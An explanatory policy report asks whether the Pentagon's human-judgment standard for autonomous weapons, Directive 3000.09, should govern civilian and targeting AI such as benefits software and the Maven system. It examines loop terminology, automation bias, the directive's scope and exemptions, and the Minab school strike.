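# Do human-in-the-loop requirements for weapons extend to other government AI?

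## The question and the terms it turns on

The best-known American rule on human judgment over machines applies to weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as DoD Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That requirement is the human-judgment standard. The directive also has a scope clause, the part of a rule that sets which systems, decisions and bodies it covers. This clause excludes, among other things, autonomous and semi-autonomous "systems that are not weapon systems". The directive binds only the Department of Defense. The CIA falls outside it, and the United States had no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons in policing or border control when the 2023 version came out, as Harvard Law School International Human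 Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* pointed out.

Most of the government AI that affects people is not a weapon. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a think-tank study of agency inventories, counted more than 3,600 uses of AI at 41 federal agencies in 2025, five times the number in 2023. Many of these do back-office work, but 17 uses at the Social Security Administration support service delivery and benefits processing, and 170 at the Department of Justice and 86 at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) support law enforcement. Agencies marked 445 uses as high-impact, the US civilian category for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies report these figures themselves and leave out uses they cannot disclose. The inventories also include planned uses.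 Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of a total of 3,611.

Should the human-judgment standard, or the reasoning behind it, also govern these other systems? People who argue about this often mean different things by "human judgment" and by "extend".

### In, on and out of the loop

Suppose a benefits agency buys a program that compares people's declared income with their tax records and can suspend payments when the two differ. The agency can run it in three ways.

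With a human in the loop, the program flags the case, but payments continue until a caseworker approves the suspension. With a human on the loop, the program suspends payments by itself, while a caseworker monitors the suspensions as they happen and can cancel any of them. With the human out of the loop, the program suspends payments and no official looks at the case unless the claimant complains.

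All three arrangements use the same software, but the result differs when the caseworker does nothing because she is busy or ill or has stopped paying attention. Her inaction leaves the claimant paid in the first arrangement and without money in the second.

Weapons show the same thing. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches the in-the-loop arrangement to what the Pentagon calls a semi-autonomous weapon, and finds the on-the-loop arrangement closest to the Pentagon's operator-supervised type. Its main example is the Altius, a drone from the defense company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an "operator on the loop", but in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive described a stricter practice, in which the operator makes the final call on whether to engage. So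 a drone that could plausibly count as an autonomous weapon reportedly runs as a semi-autonomous one, partly because of its design and partly because of operating procedure. This implies that a rule about how engineers build a system for a benefits office does not settle how the office will run it.

Official usage is not quite consistent either. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine describes current "human in the loop" systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions", and envisages a move to systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. Read strictly, this description is narrower than the common meaning of "human in the loop", which allows the machine to propose an action as long as a person approves it.

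### Decision support, automation bias and meaningful control

In its first mode, the benefits program is a decision-support system, meaning software that ranks, scores or recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person. A human is in the loop by definition. This can mean the software needs less oversight, depending on how much of the decision it has already made by the time the person sees the case.

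The federal inventories show how hard this is to judge. Brookings matched more than a thousand entries between the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that agencies had moved out of the higher-risk category, including nine Justice Department law-enforcement uses. Software that triages threats at FBI field offices was among the 32. For more than half of them, the agency's reason was that the output was not "the principal basis" for a decision. An agent presumably decides what to do about each threat she reads, but the triage list also determines which threats she reads first, and those at the bottom can go unread without anyone formally deciding to skip them.

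Automation bias, a separate difficulty, is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. For example, the caseworker might approve the suspension because the program flagged the case, even though a payslip in the file explains the mismatch. She need not be lazy or careless to do this. If the program has been right in most of the cases she remembers, trusting it is a sensible habit, but the habit fails when the program is wrong, which is when the agency relies on her to catch the error. Experiments can measure how strong the effect is and in which tasks it occurs, but the definition alone implies that a human in the loop does not guarantee human judgment.

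Meaningful human control is a broader standard, meant to cover what the loop terms leave out. It requires that people be able to understand, direct and answer for what a system does. The phrase comes from treaty talks on autonomous weapons and from philosophy. A caseworker who approves each suspension but sees only a score fails the requirement to understand. A colleague who is only on the loop, but who sees the two income figures side by side and has the time and authority to cancel the suspension, may meet the standard.

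According to Just Security, though, people use the phrase interchangeably with "effective human control" and "appropriate human judgment", and none of the three has an agreed meaning. The Pentagon's wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has been a centerpiece of the US position in the United Nations talks, as the think tank CNAS (2023) notes, but the 2023 directive again left it unexplained, according to the Arms Control Association. The vagueness is deliberate. The US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which the weapon operates.

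Just Security lists some of the factors that determine what is appropriate: the system's function, the time available, the operating environment and the ways the system might fail. None of these is specific to weapons, so a welfare office could apply them too. But because the standard has no fixed content, an agency can declare that whatever it already does is appropriate.

### Three meanings of "extend"

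One way to extend the weapons standard to other systems is to keep its wording but replace "the use of force" with something like "the denial of a benefit". The resulting rule is a design requirement that the system allow officials to exercise judgment. A screen with a working cancel button, plus some training, might be enough to comply.

A second possibility is to keep the directive's purpose without its wording. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticizes the directive's ambiguity but values its reference to human judgment, because it considers such judgment essential for compliance with international humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of war. In civilian government, the equivalent purpose is to ensure that decisions are lawful, that an official answers for them, and that someone can correct them. Human judgment before a decision takes effect is one way to do this. Testing, written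 reasons, audits and appeals are others, and several of them are hard to provide during a battle.

The third meaning is a human sign-off on every decision, which is probably what most people picture when they hear "human in the loop". The weapons rule's human-judgment standard does not require operators to be in constant control, and the directive permits, subject to conditions, weapons that select and engage targets with no further human input. An advocate who asks for sign-off on every benefits decision "as with weapons" is therefore asking for more than the weapons rule requires.

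In the benefits program, an agency could require sign-off on every decision and serve the purpose worse than if it required none. Suppose a caseworker approves every suspension, at three a minute, from a screen that shows a name and a score. The letter to the claimant gives no reasons, and an appeal takes a year, during which she receives nothing. The agency has sign-off on each decision but fails the purpose almost completely. Now suppose instead that no caseworker approves anything. The program sends the claimant a letter that sets out the two income figures and gives her thirty days to object. If she objects, payment continues until an official has heard her. If she does not, the program suspends the payment. This version serves the purpose far better. A claimant who cannot read the letter will still lose money with no human having looked at her case, but a better notice or a phone call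 would address that failure, while a caseworker clicking "approve" would not.

Real rules combine these meanings. The Pentagon already has a sign-off rule for AI outside weapons, in a software development instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. This approval rule applies only to those functions, but all AI-generated code must go through code review and security testing, developers stay accountable for it, and teams must keep a record of the models they used.

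Human sign-off works poorly for some other systems. Government Executive (2026) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs listed 215 high-impact uses, more than any other agency. One of them summarizes clinical data, so it produces no discrete decision for a person to approve, although a bad summary could still mislead a doctor. Another is called "AI Behavioral Anomaly Detection w/ Automated Enforcement". If the name is accurate, the software acts on its own, and waiting for approval might make it much less useful.

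### Whom each kind of rule binds

The same rule can also have very different force depending on the legal instrument that contains it. A DHS directive, which is an order from the department's leadership to its own staff, currently prohibits relying solely on AI output for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or denials of government benefits. Superiors within the department enforce the directive and can relax it. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports a revision that lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its prohibitions, where law, regulation and government-wide policy allow. An applicant whom the department turned down on AI output alone would ordinarily have no ground to sue on the directive itself. If Congress put the rule into a statute, it would bind the leadership as well, only Congress could repeal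 it, and courts could enforce it, although who could sue would depend on how Congress wrote the law. In a contract, the rule would bind the agency and its vendor, and generally only those two could enforce it, by withholding payment, ending the contract or suing. An individual right would let the applicant take the agency to a court or regulator whether or not anyone in government wanted the matter raised. Such rights usually rest on a statute or a constitution, so the categories overlap. European data-protection law gives people a right of this kind against certain decisions that a machine makes with no meaningful human involvement.

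The instrument matters because the executive branch can change a directive without a vote in Congress. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War, the administration's current title for the Secretary of Defense, to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum is dated June 5, so the update was due in early September.

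A memo can be weaker than a directive. In 2021 the Pentagon circulated a memo with six tenets for responsible AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, published a review of how ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects were following them. Officials on four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, the GAO official who directed the review, said the 2021 document is only a memo and "not a department instruction".

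Statutes are harder to undo, but they are also much harder to pass. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported the panel's approval in July. Such provisions usually go into the annual defense authorization act. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its version that month by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate failed to open debate on its own, and neither bill was law by mid-November. Both bills expire if Congress does not finish by January 3, 2027.

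The government and AI companies are fighting over contract clauses because a clause can restrain either side. In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over, among other things, the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The June memorandum then ordered agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). The government also uses the threat of termination to enforce its own conditions. In a memo on the neutrality of language models, the White House budget office asks agencies to draft terms that support termination for default if a vendor refuses to correct a breach. The Pentagon issued templates for such terms in October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract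 templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), which relies on reporting by DefenseScoop. A vendor can therefore require human judgment in its terms of sale, but the requirement will last only as long as the government is willing to buy on those terms.

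## The Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026). The current version took effect on January 25, 2023. According to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the department updated the directive because of advances in technology and changes in the department's structure and in the security environment, but left its core unchanged. The human-judgment standard kept almost the same wording, but the definitions, exemptions and scope clause changed, and some of those changes affect how far the standard could reach beyond weapons.

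### Who selects the target

The glossary in the directive's 2023 version sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is designed to let an operator end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, but it still counts as autonomous because the operator does not choose the targets.

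Suppose an operator wants to destroy enemy tanks with an armed drone. The weapon is semi-autonomous if she selects one formation and the drone then tracks it, times the shot and guides the missile to it. The weapon is autonomous if she tells the drone to patrol a valley for an hour and attack any tank of a given model. She has still chosen the place, time and type of target, but the glossary treats a tank model as a general class, too broad to be a specific target group. If she can also watch the patrol and call off each attack, the weapon is operator-supervised.

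A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them and rank the ones she has selected, as long as she keeps control over the decision to select. The glossary sets no minimum for how long she looks or how much she sees, so a weapon whose operator accepts each proposed target after two seconds is still semi-autonomous. Homing missiles that nobody controls after launch also count as semi-autonomous, provided that tactics and training maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the targets the operator selected.

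The 2012 and 2023 versions of the Department of Defense's glossary both define an operator as a person, so the 2023 change from "human operator" to "operator" does not alter the meaning. The change to the definition of target selection may matter more. In 2012, it meant the determination that forces will engage a target. Since 2023, it has meant the identification of a target for engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon may identify potential targets, but its operator does the selecting, so the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons now depends largely on the word "potential". If an operator accepts nearly everything the software proposes, it is hard to say when a potential target became a selected one.

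### Why the directive does not require a human in the loop

A rule that required a human in the loop would have to ban autonomous weapons, since by definition they can engage targets without an operator's approval. The directive instead sets out how officials approve such weapons. Its standard covers how the weapons are designed and does not specify when people exercise their judgment. In the valley example, the commander might exercise all of her judgment before takeoff, by checking that no civilians use the road and no friendly unit drives the same model of tank, and by limiting the patrol to an hour. The department decides whether this is an appropriate level of judgment.

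Under the directive, if a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended, it must either end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. Further human input is therefore a fallback for when the plan fails, and the weapon doesn't need it if it ends the engagement.

Officials sometimes describe a stricter practice than the directive requires. In a June 2026 press statement reported by NDTV, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This may accurately describe current practice, although much depends on which decisions count as critical. But the department could abandon the practice without changing the directive.

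### The duties behind the standard

The standard has little content of its own, so most of its requirements in practice come from the duties that the Department of Defense lists alongside it. The most detailed duties concern testing. Developers must verify the hardware and software, then test the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. If the weapon includes AI, they must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram it on new data. Later changes to the system require more testing, and the service that owns the weapon must monitor for changes in the design or operating environment that would make earlier results unreliable.

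A second group of duties limits what the weapon does once it is running. It must complete engagements within a timeframe and a geographic area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. The 2023 text is tighter here than the 2012 version, which mentioned only the timeframe. The geographic limit matters most for a weapon that loiters, since an hour over a whole province carries quite different risks for people who are not targets than an hour over one valley.

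Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon's screen readily, and it should show, for example, which actions they need to perform and which the system will. It must also give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. The military services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate judgment, and must legally review each weapon.

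How strict these measures are depends on how much risk the department accepts. In 2012 the Department of Defense wrote that they "will ensure" that weapons work as anticipated, and in 2023 it replaced this with "provide sufficient confidence". The new promise is weaker but probably more honest, because no test program can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an enemy who is trying to fool it. The 2023 glossary adds that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, so a weapon can't meet the standard by never firing.

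A benefits agency could adopt most of these duties with little rewording. It could test its program on realistic cases, test again after each update, limit the program to certain kinds of claim, show caseworkers which steps the software performs, and give them a way to turn it off. None of these measures requires a person to approve each case. But the directive would give the agency no duties to claimants, such as sending notice, giving reasons or hearing appeals. The directive's duties serve commanders and operators, and it covers people outside the chain of command mainly through the law of war and a requirement to account for risks to non-targets.

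### Senior review and its four exemptions

Certain autonomous weapons also need senior review, in which specified top officials must approve them before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second.

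At the first review, officials check whether the weapon's design will give people the capabilities they need to exercise judgment, whether its targeting logic accounts for risks to non-targets, and whether the testing plan is adequate given the possible consequences of a mistake. At the second, they check that the interface, training and doctrine have been shown to let people exercise judgment, and that the legal review is complete. A modified version must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments or targets are so different that it falls outside what the officials approved.

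The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon from this process:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend installations with personnel, or vehicles and vessels with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that select only materiel as targets and defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels;
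- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as some kinds of jamming.

A gun that shoots down missiles heading for a crewed ship is the natural example of the second kind. An operator who had to approve each shot might be too slow to save the ship. The third exemption is new in 2023, and the case for it seems weaker because the weapon may be protecting a vessel with nobody on board. Perhaps the drafters expected the military to operate so many uncrewed vessels that losing them would be unacceptable, but they gave no reason in the text.

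These weapons skip only the senior review. The human-judgment standard and its duties still apply, and whoever decides that a weapon is exempt must document the decision both before development and before fielding. Both versions of the directive allow autonomous weapons that select people as targets, but only if senior officials approve them. The 2012 version let supervised defensive weapons skip the review "with the exception of selecting humans as targets", and the 2023 version has much the same effect because it limits the exemption to materiel.

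The 2012 directive required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform not start selecting targets that no authorized operator had selected if it lost its communications link. The 2023 version dropped this rule. The change may matter less than it appears to, because a drone designed to choose its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode and so would need senior review. But reviewers can approve such a drone, whereas under the old rule it could not have qualified as an exempt semi-autonomous weapon.

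The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, if one of the reviewing officials asks. The 2012 directive did not let the Deputy Secretary waive the legal review. The 2023 directive drops that exception, although the services must still conduct legal reviews under a separate requirement. The waiver does not cover the human-judgment standard in either version.

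Little is known about how often officials have approved, changed or rejected weapons under the directive, or granted waivers. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons are in the review process. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the procedure, which looks demanding on paper, has ever stopped a bad weapon or how much it has delayed good ones. This is a problem for anyone who holds the directive up as a model for civilian agencies.

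### What the scope clause leaves out

Both versions list the things to which the directive does not apply.

| Excluded matter | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Autonomous and semi-autonomous systems for cyberspace operations | Autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities |
| Unarmed platforms | Those without a crew | Those with or without a crew |
| Munitions | Unguided, or guided manually by the operator | The same |
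| Mines and unexploded ordnance | Excluded | Excluded |
| Systems that are not weapon systems | Not listed | Excluded |

The last row probably made explicit a limit that already existed. The 2012 version applied only to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so it did not cover a logistics program, whether or not the exclusions mentioned one. This fits the account of Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. He said in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* that one aim of the update was to clarify the language so that people inside and outside the Pentagon would understand it the same way.

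Decision-support software that is not a weapon system falls within the directive's new exclusion, although some people online claim that the 2023 update extended the directive to such software. The mistake is easy to make because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that decision-support software also performs, such as identifying potential targets and cueing them to an operator. The directive covers these functions only when they are part of a weapon system. For example, a program at headquarters might find a building in satellite images and put it at the top of a list, after which an officer approves it and a crew fires a guided missile at it. The directive covers the missile but not the program, even if the program had more influence on which building the missile hit.

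The boundary is less clear than this example suggests. The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the department's dictionary of military terms, and it does not specify when software that sends data to a weapon counts as part of it. Targeting software connected directly to a launcher would be harder to classify than a list on a headquarters screen.

The exclusion of unarmed platforms has a similar effect. If a surveillance drone automatically selects a person to follow and sends that person's location to an armed drone, the directive applies only to the armed drone. The 2012 text excluded unarmed platforms only when they had no crew, but the 2023 text also excludes crewed ones.

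#### Cyber operations

Neither version explains why cyber is excluded. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 directive, has since said the group left cyber out because a new policy on autonomy was already hard to agree on, and adding cyber would have involved so many more offices that the effort might have failed. If he is right, the exclusion isn't evidence that the drafters thought human judgment mattered less in cyber operations.

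The directive applies to non-lethal and non-kinetic force, including some forms of electronic attack. An autonomous jammer that blinds a radar therefore has to meet the human-judgment standard, although it can skip senior review. Oddly, autonomous malware that shuts down the same radar does not have to meet the standard.

Cyber operations do have rules of their own. In section 394 of title 10 of the US Code, Congress affirmed the Secretary of Defense's authority to conduct them, and in 2018 a classified presidential memorandum, NSPM-13, set out a process for approving offensive operations. As far as the public record shows, these rules cover who may authorize an operation and set no public standard for how much judgment the software must leave to people once the operation is under way.

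### The AI Ethical Principles

In February 2020 the department adopted five AI Ethical Principles, which also cover its AI outside weapons. Under these principles, its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Dana Deasy, then the department's chief information officer, said in Military Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020) that the principles apply to both combat and non-combat uses.

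Under the first principle, personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use. This resembles the weapons standard but is much broader, because it is not limited to the use of force. It is also weaker, because it governs how people behave rather than how systems are designed. A weapon that leaves its operator no room for judgment breaches the weapons standard, however careful the operator is, but an official could arguably comply with the first principle by being careful, even if her software leaves her very little room for judgment.

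Two of the other principles do apply to design. Traceability requires that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and that methods and data sources be open to audit. Governability requires the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. The Defense Innovation Board, the advisory body that proposed the principles after a 15-month process, had considered explicitly requiring that humans be able to switch a system off. It compromised on "human or automated disengagement or deactivation", and the department then removed the reference to humans. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, attributed most of the rewording to lawyers and maintained that it kept the board's intent. He also pointed out that the final text on traceability was broader than the draft,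 because it replaced "technical experts" with all relevant personnel.

The principles include no procedure for enforcing them, such as officials who must approve a system or a stage at which it can be rejected. For weapons, the 2023 directive adds one. It requires weapons to comply with the principles and makes the senior reviewers check this for weapons that contain AI. The principles were written for all of the department's AI, but they are enforced most firmly for weapons, the only area that already had a stricter rule.

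The standing of the department's Ethical Principles is somewhat uncertain in 2026. The department's January 2026 AI strategy has a section headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", which promises "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism", according to Defense One (2026). The section objects to models with ideological "tuning". The strategy also requires officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI service contracts, which would presumably make it harder for a vendor to insist on human approval where the law does not. But GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, still describes Responsible AI as the department's approach to implementing the Ethical Principles. The principles seem to remain formal policy, with less support from the leadership than they had in 2020.

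They also have few staff behind them. The division in charge of Responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, as Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports from the same GAO review. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's implementation plan were incomplete. The council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department told GAO they had run into problems during that time that more collaboration could have helped with. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing needs, but officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganization.

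These figures suggest that applying a principle to hundreds of AI projects takes more people than reviewing a limited class of weapons. They measure administration, though, not whether people using the department's AI exercise good judgment, which they might do without a council's help.

Some specialists use the weapons wording more broadly than the directive does. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that exercising appropriate levels of human judgment "over a military AI system" requires a robust understanding of the system's operating boundaries, gained through development, testing and training. His advice, which he did not limit to weapons, applies equally to a program that ranks intelligence reports, but the directive does not require it there.

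### The revision that President Trump ordered

The presidential memorandum of June 2026 that ordered an update of the directive within 90 days only loosely describes what the new version should contain. The White House wants it to account for rapidly evolving AI capabilities and ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. It must also be consistent with the memorandum's general policy, which calls for faster adoption and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum does not mention human judgment over the use of force. The closest requirement is controllability, defined as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A human on the loop would satisfy this definition, and so, perhaps, would someone who reviewed the results afterward and adjusted the system. The drafters could keep or weaken the human-judgment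 standard and still comply with the order.

The department appears not to have published a revision by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, though it may have finished one without releasing it. The targeting doctrine it revised in April became known only because Bloomberg reviewed a copy, as NDTV reports. The 2023 version remains the latest public text, so there is no new scope clause to compare with the old ones.

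The department is reorganizing around the weapons the directive regulates. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to reach initial operating capability by October 1, 2027. The Pentagon wants it to have "service-like authorities" and plans to consult Congress by the end of December about acquisition powers.

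This bears on the revision because the directive divides its duties by type of organization. Combatant commands must use weapons as approved, while the military departments, the defense agencies and Special Operations Command must design weapons for human judgment, test them and submit them for review. A new command that both buys and uses autonomous weapons would come under the directive, which covers every part of the department, but the current text does not name it among the organizations responsible for design, testing and submission for review. The revision would be the obvious place to add it.

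The definitions may also change. In July 2026, before the 90 days were up, Noah Tan argued in Just Security that they need an update but not an overhaul, because people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. If he is right, the 2023 revision did not achieve the common understanding that Horowitz hoped for. Part of the difficulty is that some weapons, such as the Altius drone, can work in more than one way.

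The directive is not entirely clear about weapons whose autonomous mode is not meant to be used. Its main text requires senior review for any weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, unless another exemption applies. But the flow chart for helping officials decide whether a review is necessary includes the question of whether the weapon is "only intended to be used" as a semi-autonomous one. If a service buys a drone with an autonomous mode and promises never to switch it on, the main text seems to require senior review, but someone following the chart could conclude that the drone needs none. A small edit could fix this, such as basing the chart's question on the modes the weapon has. That would fit Tan's view that the existing definitions are worth keeping.

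### The Geneva talks

International rules could eventually constrain the directive. The Congressional Research Service notes that a growing number of states and nongovernmental organizations want lethal autonomous weapons regulated or banned. The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2023 its member states asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of a possible instrument on these weapons and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The states did not decide in advance whether the instrument would be binding.

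The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. This favors general phrases that governments can interpret in their own way, as the United States does with "appropriate levels of human judgment". The group's mandate also covers only lethal autonomous weapons. A treaty within that mandate might require far more human control than the directive does, but it would not govern a benefits program. It would cover software that recommends targets to an officer only if the member states agreed to treat that software as part of a weapon.

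## Targeting software that recommends but does not fire

No treaty settles whether software that picks out targets counts as part of a weapon, and none is likely to soon. Mother Jones reports that nearly 100 countries pushed to adopt binding rules on autonomous weapons quickly at the Geneva conference in November 2026, but that the meeting ended with an agreement to spend two more years on proposals, which may be optional. The United States and Israel, which have both used targeting software on a large scale, were among the countries that opposed binding rules.

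### How a building becomes a target

Suppose a navy wants to find missile stores along an enemy coast. Its targeting software combines raw data from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals with older judgments from intelligence databases, such as an entry that labels one warehouse a naval depot. The software puts all of this on one screen, classifies what it finds and ranks the warehouse against other possible targets. It may also recommend a weapon and assemble a strike package, a plan that pairs the target with a means of attacking it.

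At this point the warehouse is only a nominated target. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and targeteers (specialists in developing targets) review the nomination, and a commander approves or rejects it. If she approves, a crew enters the coordinates into a missile and fires it.

A human is in the loop, since nobody fires until the commander approves. But she decides only whether to strike this warehouse, after the software has strongly influenced which of several thousand buildings she reviews, in what order and with what description.

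Because the program doesn't fire anything, the directive's scope clause can exclude it while still covering the missile. The missile's developers must show that the missile works as intended, but the directive doesn't require anyone to show that the program labels buildings correctly.

The opposing view is that the directive covers targeting software once the military integrates it into a weapon system. This view has decent textual support. Semi-autonomous weapons perform some of the same functions, and the Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system broadly, as one or more weapons together with all the related equipment, services and personnel they need to be self-sufficient. If a program sends coordinates straight to a launcher that has no other source of targets, the launcher arguably needs the program, so the design and testing duties should apply to both. A cruise missile, by contrast,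 doesn't need any particular program, because it will fly to whatever coordinates its crew enters. The argument is therefore stronger for software tied closely to one weapon than for headquarters software that serves many.

This gives developers an incentive to keep the program separate and have a sailor retype the coordinates. They may then avoid the directive's testing duties, even though retyping does nothing to check the target.

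### The Maven Smart System

The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built under a $1.3 billion Pentagon contract. Maven combines satellite images, drone feeds, radar and signals intelligence, and it classifies targets, recommends weapons and generates strike packages in near real time, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in the air campaign that began on February 28, 2026.

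*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 within a month. Accounts differ on how many of the first day's targets the software proposed. Military Times, drawing on The Washington Post, says the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets.

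Accounts also differ on what Anthropic's model Claude does inside Maven. Military Times describes it as ranking targets by strategic importance and drafting a legal justification for each strike. A New York Times article, republished in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. If the same system supplies both the target and the first draft of the legal case for striking it, a lawyer in a hurry may edit that draft instead of starting from the facts.

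Military Times also cites Defense Department data showing that Maven correctly identifies objects roughly 60% of the time. People review the software's output before anyone fires, so this does not mean that 40% of strikes hit the wrong thing, but it does mean that reviewers have many errors to catch.

Adm. Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, has said that AI cuts processes that took hours or days to seconds, but that humans keep the final authority over strikes, Defence Industry Europe reports. Officers quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* also distinguish AI that supports the sequence from detection to attack from AI that controls it. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that at this pace operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence, and that it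 is becoming harder to ensure meaningful human control over what forces strike.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile strike hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, though other counts are higher. According to press reports that Just Security summarizes, a preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were likely responsible and traced the error to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

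No official finding on AI's role is public. In March, Central Command declined to say whether AI played a role, citing the investigation, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, according to O'Connor. Both the House and Senate defense bills contain language meant to require the Pentagon to release the report, but neither bill is law.

The remaining accounts are mostly anonymous, and they conflict. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, heard much the same from former military officials. Bloomberg later reported, citing people involved in the internal review, that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets and that some Central Command personnel trusted its recommendations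 too much. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes that even Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

The accounts agree much more closely about the data. The military's records still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard years after walls had separated the school from the neighboring base. The Decoder reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

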